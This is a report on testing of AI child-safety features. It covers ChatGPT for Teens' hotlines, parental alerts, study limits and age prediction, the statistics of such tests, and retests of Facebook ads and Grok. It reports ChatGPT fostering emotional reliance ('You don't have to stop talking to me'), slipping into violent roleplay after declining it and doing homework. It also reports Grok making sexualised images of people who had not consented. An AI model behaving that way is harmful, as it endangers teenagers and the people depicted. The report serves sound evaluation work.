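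The averages combine very different results across conditions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and from 64% to 32% on psychosis prompts. On suicide and self-harm prompts, it fell from 88% to 77%, although 88% of replies offered some resource in both rounds. On substance use prompts, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource on 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts judged that none of these prompts needed one.

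OpenAI responded that its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources appearing for under-18 users during the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*, Axios). Both results could be right. Substance use may come up far more often in real teenagers' conversations than in the test prompts, and the total number of hotline resources shown would also rise if OpenAI put more accounts into the teen mode. The useful figure would be the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, and only OpenAI can calculate that for real users.

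Omitting a hotline also doesn't in itself break OpenAI's promise, which was to encourage real-world support. The rise in replies pointing to a trusted adult fits that promise. The institute applied its own standard, which requires ChatGPT to offer a resource on at least 95% of the prompts that warrant one for each severe harm. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, on psychosis and mania, and on disordered eating. The standard seems reasonable for a product aimed at 13-year-olds, but failing to meet it doesn't make OpenAI's announcement false.

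The replies also became about half as long, but on matched prompts their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to nearly tenth. Before the launch, almost every reply to a warranted prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards 13% did. The clinical reviewers still judged much of the advice sound and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager with an eating disorder hide her behaviour from her mother.

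Fowler wrote that on several measures ChatGPT "actually performed worse after Teen mode arrived". The timing is accurate, but teen mode may not be the cause. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and the institute acknowledges that its design can't separate the two effects. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds would have helped distinguish them. If hotlines had disappeared from responses to adult accounts at the same rate, a model change would be the likelier explanation.

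The institute also did not calculate how often its scorers agreed with one another. This omission hardly matters for hotlines, since a reply either names one or doesn't, but it matters more for judging whether ChatGPT sounds like a friend. The testers worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area and did not test voice conversations, group chats or image generation.

### Roleplay, friendship and breaks

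ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both rounds. It also generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. ChatGPT passed these tests, but it was already refusing such requests before the launch, so the new mode did not create the refusals.

ChatGPT refused less firmly when the roleplay was violent or only implicitly romantic. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. In one test, ChatGPT declined to play a scene involving a threat with a gun, then began narrating it in the next sentence. It also played the partner of a jealous user when the tester never mentioned romance directly.

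To check the promise about emotional dependence, the testers sent 168 prompts from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old in both rounds. Most of the answers were functionally identical, and several matched almost word for word. When the user said friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, made a similar point about alerts and homework. Torney said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

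This is stronger evidence against a safety claim than the hotline figures, because OpenAI had announced stricter limits on such language. A hidden model change is also a weaker explanation here, because it would have had to cancel out an improvement from the teen mode. But the institute reads the limits strictly, and objects both to answers in which ChatGPT described fears and desires and to phrases such as "I understand", which many people would take as ordinary politeness.

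The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the number of messages in one chat, not on time in the app, so a teenager who starts a new chat for each question may never see one.

The result for the reminder about private images is unclear. The testers could not trigger a "check before sharing" warning by entering personal and sensitive data, and said they had found no official documentation of it. But OpenAI's announcement describes a reminder about images and illustrates it with a photo of handwritten maths notes. If the testers only typed their data, they did not meet the condition for triggering the reminder.

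### Parental alerts and the linking delay

In a separate test of the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent before starting. The testers played four teenagers, two in a suicide or self-harm crisis and two with an eating disorder. For each character, they ran conversations ranging from under five minutes to 45 minutes, and for two of them they also ran hour-long conversations. Every conversation included explicit disclosures. No alert arrived within OpenAI's one-hour target or afterward.

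The four alerts came from the main mental-health tests. Before the launch, the testers sent 990 prompts from one 13-year-old's account and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account and received two more, each within an hour of testing the topic. A headline about two alerts across 450 prompts wrongly suggests a success rate, because only 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource and no parent needs an alert for every message. The better criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated although the crisis conversations continued.

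The date of the self-harm alert fits poorly with the institute's theory that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations. The alert came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round began. The institute describes that account as having weeks of history, which can be true only if the testers had used it before the launch.

According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, specially trained reviewers evaluate self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before an alert goes out. The software might have flagged some of the test conversations, and a reviewer might then have decided not to contact the parent. An outsider who sees no alert can't tell whether this happened or the software missed the conversation.

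OpenAI's public replies rely heavily on the three-hour linking delay. The company said "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded before activation", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, replied that several accounts had passed the activation period "and still provided no notifications".

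If Siegel is right, the finding still holds, but for fewer accounts. But the timing of the conversation matters as well as how long the account was linked. Suppose a tester linked an account at noon, finished the conversation by one o'clock and left the account linked until evening. The account was linked for more than three hours, but the whole conversation took place during the delay. Publishing when each account was linked and when its conversation took place would settle how many of the failures count.

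It is also unclear what happens to a conversation during the delay. If OpenAI's system holds the alert and sends it once linking is complete, a missing alert is a failure even on a new account. If the system ignores such conversations, a missing alert isn't a failure of detection, but parents can't rely on the system to protect a teenager in crisis on the first evening. The pre-launch alert that arrived after three hours could have been a held alert if the testers started soon after linking.

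A fairer test of the institute's theory would be to use an account for ordinary homework for several weeks, then hold one explicit crisis conversation. By then the link's delay would be long over, and the account would have plenty of history, none of it sensitive. The institute warns that teenagers with accounts like this may be no better protected than those with new ones. This is plausible, but the tests covered only new accounts and accounts full of crisis prompts.

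The institute also compared ChatGPT with mental-health apps made for teenagers, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. It accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need a different system.

The visible change since the tests is in what OpenAI tells parents. An earlier version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, described how alerts work without mentioning any delay. The newer version warns that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available after linking, that they are not real-time monitoring, and that they may not identify every concern. The new wording describes the feature better but doesn't make the alerts more reliable.

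### Study Hours and Quiet Hours

During Study Hours, ChatGPT adds "@study" to the start of a teenager's messages, which puts the chat into Study Mode. The teenager can delete "@study" once per chat and continue in ordinary ChatGPT, which then completed every assignment the testers gave it.

OpenAI confirmed to Axios that this exit is intentional. The company said it chose a flexible design over a lock after consulting education experts and teenagers. Its announcement had promised only that Study Mode would be on "by default", and the institute agrees that the help page describes the feature accurately. So Study Hours works as described, but it does little to help a parent who wants to stop a child from having ChatGPT do their homework.

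The homework tests used a maths problem set and a history writing prompt, with 40 runs on each of two accounts. With Study Mode off, a reminder about it appeared in 91% of runs, but ChatGPT still did the homework in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% of runs before the launch. Even in Study Mode, a pop-up with a "Show me the answer" button appeared in 43% of replies to the 13-year-old with Study Hours on and in 90% of replies to the 17-year-old who had typed "@study". The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026), a column by Brian X. Chen, also found that the new mode still does a user's homework.

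OpenAI makes a stronger promise about Quiet Hours, which its help page describes as times when a teenager "cannot use ChatGPT". The app did shut down on schedule, but the testers got back in by changing the device's time zone. This workaround contradicts OpenAI's description and can't be explained as a design preference. OpenAI could fix it by enforcing the schedule in the parent's time zone.

### Age prediction

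All of these protections depend on ChatGPT identifying the user as a teenager. A 13-year-old who registers as an adult gets them only if OpenAI's age prediction model flags the account as a teenager's. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published in January, OpenAI said the model uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age.

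The testers registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen mode. The audit of five chatbots had also found that a chatbot could recognise a user as a child and still not act on it.

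OpenAI replied that it deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide. The prediction might therefore have worked after the seven-day test ended, but the test still shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after repeatedly giving an age of 13.

Adults write fiction and paste in children's homework, which is a reason not to switch an account at the first mention of an age. But a mistake is fairly easy to reverse, because OpenAI lets adults restore full access by confirming their age with a selfie through an outside company. Some people will dislike this, but it seems a minor problem compared with leaving a self-declared 13-year-old in the adult version for two weeks.

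OpenAI also says that users get some added content protections while it determines their age, though weaker ones than in the teen mode. In January it had promised to "default to a safer experience" when unsure of someone's age. The testers saw no added safeguards appear, but they would have seen no change if these protections applied from an account's first day. Sending the same sensitive prompts from a new account and from a verified adult's account would show whether the interim protections exist.

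### The institute's funding and the headlines

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes some of its money from industry, and OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News. Earlier in 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI were both supporting a California ballot measure on children and AI, which Common Sense Media had written. The assessment was severe despite these ties, which could have encouraged leniency. Common Sense Media also has some interest in showing that companies' own safeguards fall short, because it is campaigning for the mandatory independent audits that the measure would require.

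The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children, the lowest of its five ratings. One serious failure in crisis detection is enough to produce this rating, which isn't an average. It also doesn't mean that ChatGPT had become worse overall. The institute had already given ChatGPT's mental-health support the same rating in November 2025.

News outlets disagreed about how much had failed. ABC News carried an Associated Press story whose headline said "some" guardrails don't work as promised. NPR's headline said "most", and its story attributed that judgement to Siegel's team. The written assessment's summary says that some protections held up, others failed and some got worse, and that the guardrails "frequently" don't work. The assessment does not say whether most of them failed.

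It is safer to say that some of the safeguards failed than that most did. "Most" is defensible if a safeguard has to withstand a teenager who wants to get around it, because Study Hours, Quiet Hours and the homework reminder all fail that test. Judged against what OpenAI announced, the limits on friend-like language failed, and the alerts probably failed too on however many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. Study Hours passed by that standard, the image reminder had no clear result, and a week was too short to conclude that age prediction had failed.

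## What a given number of trials can show

The finding about ChatGPT's parental alerts comes from a little over a dozen accounts, and the finding about crisis hotlines comes from 201 prompts. Whether those numbers are large enough depends first on the claim. If a company says that adults cannot message teenagers, one message that gets through refutes the claim, provided the tester met the trigger condition and read the result correctly, but no number of blocked messages can prove it, because the next adult may try something the testers didn't.

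Many safety claims are about reducing harm rather than preventing it. OpenAI says its safeguards for teenagers "help reduce exposure" to harmful content. Even a hundred harmful answers can't refute this on their own, because "reduce" compares how often teenagers meet such content with and without the safeguards. Testing such a claim may take hundreds of trials.

The alerts fall between these two cases. A parent who links an account presumably expects the software to catch most crises, though no one expects it to catch every one. The test therefore has to estimate the share of crises that trigger an alert, even if none do in the trials.

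### When nothing happens

Suppose that alerts go out in a share p of crisis conversations. The chance of no alert in one conversation is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If n conversations produce no alert, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true alert rate is below a certain limit. If the rate were above that limit, a run of n conversations without an alert would happen less than one time in twenty. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended 3/n to surgeons reporting operations without complications.

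| Independent trials in which the event never happened | Upper limit on its true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twelve accounts without an alert would put the true alert rate for such accounts below about 22%, which would be poor for a feature parents may rely on in an emergency. But the calculation should include only accounts past the three-hour linking delay, and Common Sense Media hasn't published how many of the twelve were past it. If six were, the limit rises to 39%, and if three were, it rises to 63%.

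The same formula works when a test finds no failures. YouTube rejected all 20 false election ads in a 2022 test, which is compatible with approving up to 14% of similar ads. A safeguard that gets through 300 trials without failing probably fails less than 1% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate could matter on a large product. If a million teenagers each had one crisis conversation (an invented figure), it would mean 10,000 failures.

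The upper limit is not a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using it as one out of caution can backfire in later decisions. The paper recommends combining the result with whatever else is known, which for the alerts includes the four that arrived on heavily used accounts.

### The same prompts, twice

Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, about 66 of the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource got a hotline, and afterwards about 46 did, a fall of ten percentage points. If the two rounds had used different prompts, the usual test would be to divide that fall by its standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation. The standard error here is 4.4 points, so the result is 2.2. When nothing has really changed, chance produces a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 about one time in twenty.

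The testers used the same prompts in both rounds, though, which allows a better comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because some questions are easy for both and others are hard for both. With a yes-or-no result, the test uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the launch had no effect, about as many prompts should gain a hotline as lose one. The test statistic is the number that lost one minus the number that gained one, divided by the square root of their sum.

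Prompts that lost a hotline outnumber those that gained one by 20, but the assessment doesn't give the total number that changed, which could be anything from 20 to 112. At the low end, 20 prompts lost their hotline and none gained one. At the high end, all 66 prompts that had a hotline lost it, and 46 others gained one.

The results by topic narrow this range, assuming the testers scored each prompt once per round. On substance use, the share of replies with a hotline rose from 4% to 58%. The smallest number of prompts that fits both percentages is 24, with one hotline before and 14 after, so at least 13 prompts gained one. On suicide and self-harm, the share fell from 88% to 77%. The smallest number that fits is 26, with 23 hotlines before and 20 after, so at least 17 prompts must have had one both times. Therefore, at most 29 of the 46 hotlines in the later round could be new.

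| Case | Lost a hotline | Gained a hotline | Changed | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes possible | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4.5 |
| Fewest, given the topic results | 33 | 13 | 46 | 2.9 |
| Most, given the topic results | 49 | 29 | 78 | 2.3 |
| Most changes possible | 66 | 46 | 112 | 1.9 |

The overall fall in replies offering a hotline is therefore probably not due to chance. Two other declines are much less certain. About six fewer replies offered any resource, but if the result changed for ten or more prompts, the test statistic is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The decline on suicide and self-harm is the assessment's most alarming, but if that topic had 26 prompts, the difference is only three replies. Three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

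A before-and-after test is easier to interpret if the testers know how much results vary without a release. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The institute could have run a null test by sending the 201 prompts from two similar accounts in the same week of July.

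### Teen mode or a new model

A statistic as high as 4.5 would make chance an unlikely explanation for the fall, but it would not show that the teen mode caused it, because OpenAI was changing its models in the same weeks.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company began releasing the model GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July, four days before the first round of tests. It announced an update to the model on 6 August, during that round. A Chinese business news report, 第一财经's *OpenAI：面向免费用户 将默认模型升级为GPT-5.6 LUNA* (2026), says paying subscribers could use the new version the same day. 财联社's *OpenAI宣布：开放免费用户与ChatGPT文字畅聊* (2026) adds that the update was meant to make the model answer more directly, use simpler formatting and leave out unhelpful detail.

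The institute ran its first round on paid accounts, so its "before" replies may have come from a mix of the old and new versions. A model that leaves out more detail might well leave out a hotline when a teenager describes feeling low. The update would also explain the shorter replies. It is a plausible rival explanation, although nobody has shown that it affected hotlines.

More prompts would not show which explanation is right. With a hundred times as many prompts and the same pattern of results, the statistic would be ten times as large, but both explanations would still fit the fall equally well. The institute may be able to learn something by comparing the first-round replies it collected before 6 August with those it collected after. If hotlines appeared less often in the later replies, the teen mode can't have caused that part of the decline, because it didn't exist yet.

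Testing adult accounts as well would give a more direct answer. If the hotline rate had fallen by ten points on teen accounts and by eight on adult accounts (invented figures), only two points could be attributed to the teen mode. OpenAI also revised its published rules for model behaviour on 18 August, the day it announced the teen mode, so splitting results by date can't separate the effects of the two changes. Comparing teen and adult accounts would help, because some of the revisions concern users of all ages.

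### Mistakes in scoring

All these calculations assume that the scorer is right about each reply. Suppose instead that a scorer, whether a person or a model, notices 90% of failures and wrongly marks 5% of good replies as failures. Both figures are invented. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the resulting failure rate as

observed rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true rate.

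With this scorer, a chatbot that never fails appears to fail 5% of the time, while one that fails half the time appears to fail 47.5% of the time. The scorer's mistakes therefore matter most when real failures are rare. They are especially serious when a tester uses a single failure to refute an absolute claim, so someone should check that failure by hand.

Testers can correct a measured rate if they know how often the scorer errs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates how often a model scorer errs from a set of replies that both people and the model have labelled. The size of that set can matter more than the number of replies the model scores. Suppose people label 200 replies, 20 of them failures, and find the error rates above. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, testers could then show that the true failure rate is below 5% only if the model marked fewer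 than about 6.2% of 1,000 further replies as failures. With 10,000 replies, the limit rises only to about 6.6%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 that people labelled.

Scoring errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison only if the scorer makes the same mistakes on both versions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student adds plain-writing rules to a chatbot and has a model grade 60 conversations with each version. The grades are practically tied, but the grading model favours long answers, which counts against the new version because its answers are shorter. The proposed remedy starts with the student grading 15 answers from each version by hand, without knowing which version wrote them.

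A scorer with that preference would have been a poor choice for ChatGPT for Teens, because the replies became much shorter. The institute used human scorers, and length could hardly have affected their hotline counts. When two versions are nearly tied, even a modest bias can make the better one look worse, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found on a set of maths questions.

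Using more prompts doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of scoring model, its instructions and its settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this uncertainty stays the same size however many items the model scores. The paper cites a re-analysis in which 31% of hypotheses tested with model-made labels led to wrong conclusions when the researchers varied the model or its instructions.

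### Twenty answers to one question

Repeating a prompt shows how consistently a chatbot answers it, but twenty answers to one prompt are less informative than answers to twenty prompts. Miller splits the uncertainty in an average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of each answer, and repetition reduces only the second.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 60 prompts 20 times each and found that 53% of the responses were harmful. Treating the responses as 1,200 independent trials gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. But 24 of the prompts never produced a harmful response and the rest usually did, so responses to the same prompt are not independent. Counting each prompt once, with its own average, gives a margin of at least 11 points. Even that margin is valid only if the 60 prompts are a random sample of what teenagers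 might type, but the researchers wrote them.

Miller found a similar problem in a standard reading test, where many questions are about the same passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

The ChatGPT alert tests used only four invented teenagers, so the accounts for each character shared a story and many of the same disclosures. If the system always treats a given story the same way, a dozen accounts amount to four independent trials, and the upper limit on the alert rate rises from 22% to 53%. The hotline prompts also come in groups, and in the depression group the number of replies with a hotline fell by at least 18, judging from the published percentages. One change in how ChatGPT handles depression could explain nearly all of that drop. If so, the statistics of 2.3 to 2.9 overstate the evidence for a general decline.

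### Why 51 of 86 is not a general failure rate

In the 2026 audit of Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, 51 of 86 safety features failed, or 59%. The margin of error calculated from those numbers, about ten points, would be meaningless for safeguards in general because the researchers did not draw the 86 features at random from a larger list. They chose the four platforms for their popularity with young people, according to Northeastern University, and left out parental controls, as Duffy reported.

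TikTok says its teen accounts have more than 50 preset safety features and settings. The researchers tested 24 features and judged that 12 failed. If those 24 came from a set of exactly 50, the failure rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 24% to 76%, depending on the 26 untested features. The features also aren't independent, since several search protections fail for the same reason.

None of this weakens the individual results. A parent who wants to know whether a stranger can find a teenager on Snapchat needs the result for that feature, not the 59% figure.

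### What a pass adds

How likely a feature is to work after passing a test depends on how many features worked to begin with and how often the test passes a broken one. We assume that 41% of features work, using the audit's pass rate as a starting point, and that a test passes 95% of working features and 30% of failing ones. The 30% is a guess, but false passes are easy to imagine. For example, a tester who enters only correctly spelled search terms will pass a filter that any typo defeats.

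| Out of 1,000 features | Pass the test | Fail the test |
|---|---|---|
| 410 that work | about 390 | about 20 |
| 590 that do not work | 177 | 413 |

About 567 features pass, and 390 of those work, so a pass raises the probability that a feature works from 41% to about 69%. A fail lowers it to about 5%. On these assumptions, a parent can treat a fail as strong evidence that a feature doesn't work and a pass as moderate evidence that it does.

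The quickest way to make a pass more informative is to catch more broken features. If the test passed only 15% of them, the chance that a passed feature works would rise from 69% to about 81%. Passing every working feature would raise it only to 70%. *The First Positive* gives a more extreme example from medicine, a screening test for a disease that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gave a false alarm, everyone who tested positive would have the disease, but with one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only about 5% of those who tested positive would have it.

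The starting assumption also matters. If 80% of a company's features work, a pass on the original test raises the probability that a given feature works to about 93%. The same passing result therefore justifies more confidence when the company has a good record than when it has a poor one.

A second pass adds evidence if the second test could catch a failure the first one missed. Starting from 69%, a pass on an independent test with the same error rates raises the probability to about 87%. Running the first script again on an unchanged filter adds almost no evidence. For example, a filter that fails only on misspelled words will pass every time the tester spells them correctly.

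## Retesting after repairs and updates

Running the same script again is more informative once the product has changed. Products change often, and companies don't always announce the changes. Fairplay pointed out, for example, that Meta's list of Instagram safety tools had no note telling parents which ones Meta had discontinued. The list also included a tool for hiding view counts, which Meta had changed so much that it no longer served its original purpose.

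Chatbots can change with even less warning. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model, its safety policies and the systems that run it without changing the address that customers' programs connect to. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of unplanned changes from 2025. Three times, rogue employees or bad updates changed the hidden instructions in the live version of Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X. Infrastructure bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude worse for weeks before anyone noticed, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

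During a gradual rollout, two accounts can have different versions on the same day, so a tester needs to confirm that an account has the update, as the testers of ChatGPT for Teens did.

### Old cases, fresh cases and a control

A company may fix only the examples that testers published, for instance by blocking "eating disorser" but no other misspelling, and its product will then pass the original test. *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a reused set of cases and a new set. The reused cases show whether known failures have been fixed or have returned, and the new cases show whether the fix works beyond the published examples.

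Fresh cases need to be about as hard as the old ones. Testers can arrange this by writing 100 misspelled searches at the start, testing them all and publishing a random half. Suppose 40 searches in each half get past the filter (invented figures). If two published and 38 unpublished searches still get through after the repair, the company has blocked the published spellings and little else. The company could also find the unpublished searches in its own logs, so testers should write some new ones for every round.

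A retest also needs a control, a case that the repair should not have affected. If a repair is supposed to stop an image tool from undressing people, the tester can ask the tool to change the colour of a coat in the same photo. If that edit fails too, the tool may be broken or the company may have switched off all editing. Testers should record the date, the app version, the country and any model name on the screen, so that others can tell which product the testers used.

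*RADE* also offers a simple measure of how much behaviour has changed between version t and the next:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x, such as an answer or a refusal. D is the share of requests whose outcome changed in either direction. For crisis hotlines in the ChatGPT tests, D was between 23% and 39%, judging from the published topic results, although the overall rate fell by only ten percentage points.

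A null test would show how much of that change was random. The measure also misses changes within a category, such as a reply that still names a hotline but gives worse advice.

### Housing advertisements on Facebook

ProPublica's tests of Facebook show why a retest should repeat the old cases. In October 2016, its reporters bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. American law forbids housing ads that indicate a racial preference.

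Facebook replied that its policies banned discriminatory targeting and that an "affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts people liked, was not the same as race. ProPublica later clarified that the ad was in the housing categories but was not for housing, which was a weakness in the test.

Facebook then said it would bar housing ads targeted by race, and in February 2017 it announced better enforcement, according to Inman's *Facebook's reportedly still allowing discriminatory housing ads* (2017). That November, *Facebook (Still) Letting Housing Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* (Angwin, Tobin and Varner, 2017) reported that ProPublica had bought dozens of rental ads and asked Facebook to hide them from groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps.

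The second test was better than the first because its ads were for housing, so Facebook's rule plainly applied. The ads again excluded African Americans, along with new groups, so Facebook had not fixed even the published case. The company called this "a failure in our enforcement", according to Jewish News' *Facebook still lets ads discriminate against Jews and other minorities*.

Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017) reported that Facebook's next remedy was to disable the option to exclude "multicultural affinity" groups until it could better prevent misuse. Outsiders can check this kind of repair by looking at the menu, but it protects only the groups in that menu. ProPublica (2018) reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance sued that year, alleging that advertisers could still discriminate against mothers, disabled people and Spanish speakers.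 ProPublica's retest had covered much the same groups.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported estimates that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Grok account replies to public posts on X, but people can also use Grok through its own app and website.

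AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% of 20,000 images the public account made at the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire, compared with under 10% on 13 and 14 January. The drop is too large to be chance, but the announced measures may not have caused it, because the second sample dates from no later than the day they were announced. By then X had also shut out nonpaying users. Unverified users had requested 78% of the earlier images, and the remaining users may have asked for different things.

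Sending set prompts avoids that problem. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

| Dates in 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
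| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from a repair or from chance. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could plausibly produce. The first batch also began on the day of the announcement, so Grok may have received some prompts before the new limits took effect.

Even a clear fall in sexualised images might not have meant that the safeguard had improved. Of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image, only seven brought a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no reply, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people. Testing harmless edits as a control would have shown how often the tool failed regardless of the request. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts, which suggests that refusing them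 was technically feasible. Grok's developer, xAI, replied "Legacy Media Lies" and did not address Reuters' detailed questions.

Other reporters tested different products and subjects. According to LBC, The Guardian asked Grok Imagine, the image tool, to put clothed women in bikinis and got short videos of them undressing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how a reporter at The Verge used photos of himself, and Grok undressed him in the app, on the website and through its chat interface on X. His photos were a useful new test because the public outcry had mostly concerned women. The announcement's promise covered only "the Grok account", so the results from the app and the website don't contradict it, although few readers would have noticed that limit.

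In March, xAI's lawyers made a much broader claim, telling an Amsterdam court that stringent safeguards had been in place since 20 January and denying that Grok still allowed such images. Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, had used Grok to make a sexualised video of a real person from a single photo on 9 March, the same day the companies sent it that denial in writing. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the judges cited this timing when they ordered the companies to stop.

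According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED found in June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. Finding these images doesn't establish whether Grok would still make new ones.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and that Virginia called X's January statements "false, deceptive or misleading". Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tests and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". If so, the January percentages are a poor guide to what Grok does now.

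### Whether publicity brings repair

Facebook and X both acted after bad publicity, but they might have acted anyway. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini looked for better evidence of whether publicity prompts companies to act. An earlier audit, *Gender Shades*, had named IBM, Microsoft and Face++ for software that often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software on the same photographs, along with software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

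Raji and Buolamwini retested the facial analysis products of IBM, Microsoft and Face++ after the Gender Shades audit had publicly named the three companies. All three had released new versions, and their error rates in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The results are good evidence that the named companies improved, but weaker evidence that they improved because they were named. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so their results can't show whether those two had been improving as well.

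*Saving Face* (2020), by Raji, Buolamwini and others, used a new set of photographs. By then a public audit had named Amazon too, and Amazon had updated its software. Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps between groups on gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new photographs but less fully to other tasks. That could be because the companies repaired only what the audits had measured, but gaps may also be easier to reduce in gender classification.

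Newer work relies more on examples. *AI auditing* (2024) compares audits from several fields and judges that journalists' audits had the most impact. It examines two of the most prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, which may be prominent partly because their investigations brought change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds the case of Twitter, which acknowledged a problem with its automatic photo cropping and stopped using the software for most previews. Neither paper compares the companies that were criticized with companies that were not.

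Some repairs come before any publicity. Béjar found a gap in Instagram's messaging restrictions in March 2025, but it appeared closed in tests that summer. Fairplay didn't publish the findings until September, so its report can't have prompted the repair. Meta may have found the fault itself or changed the messaging system for another reason.

### Detecting silent changes in a model

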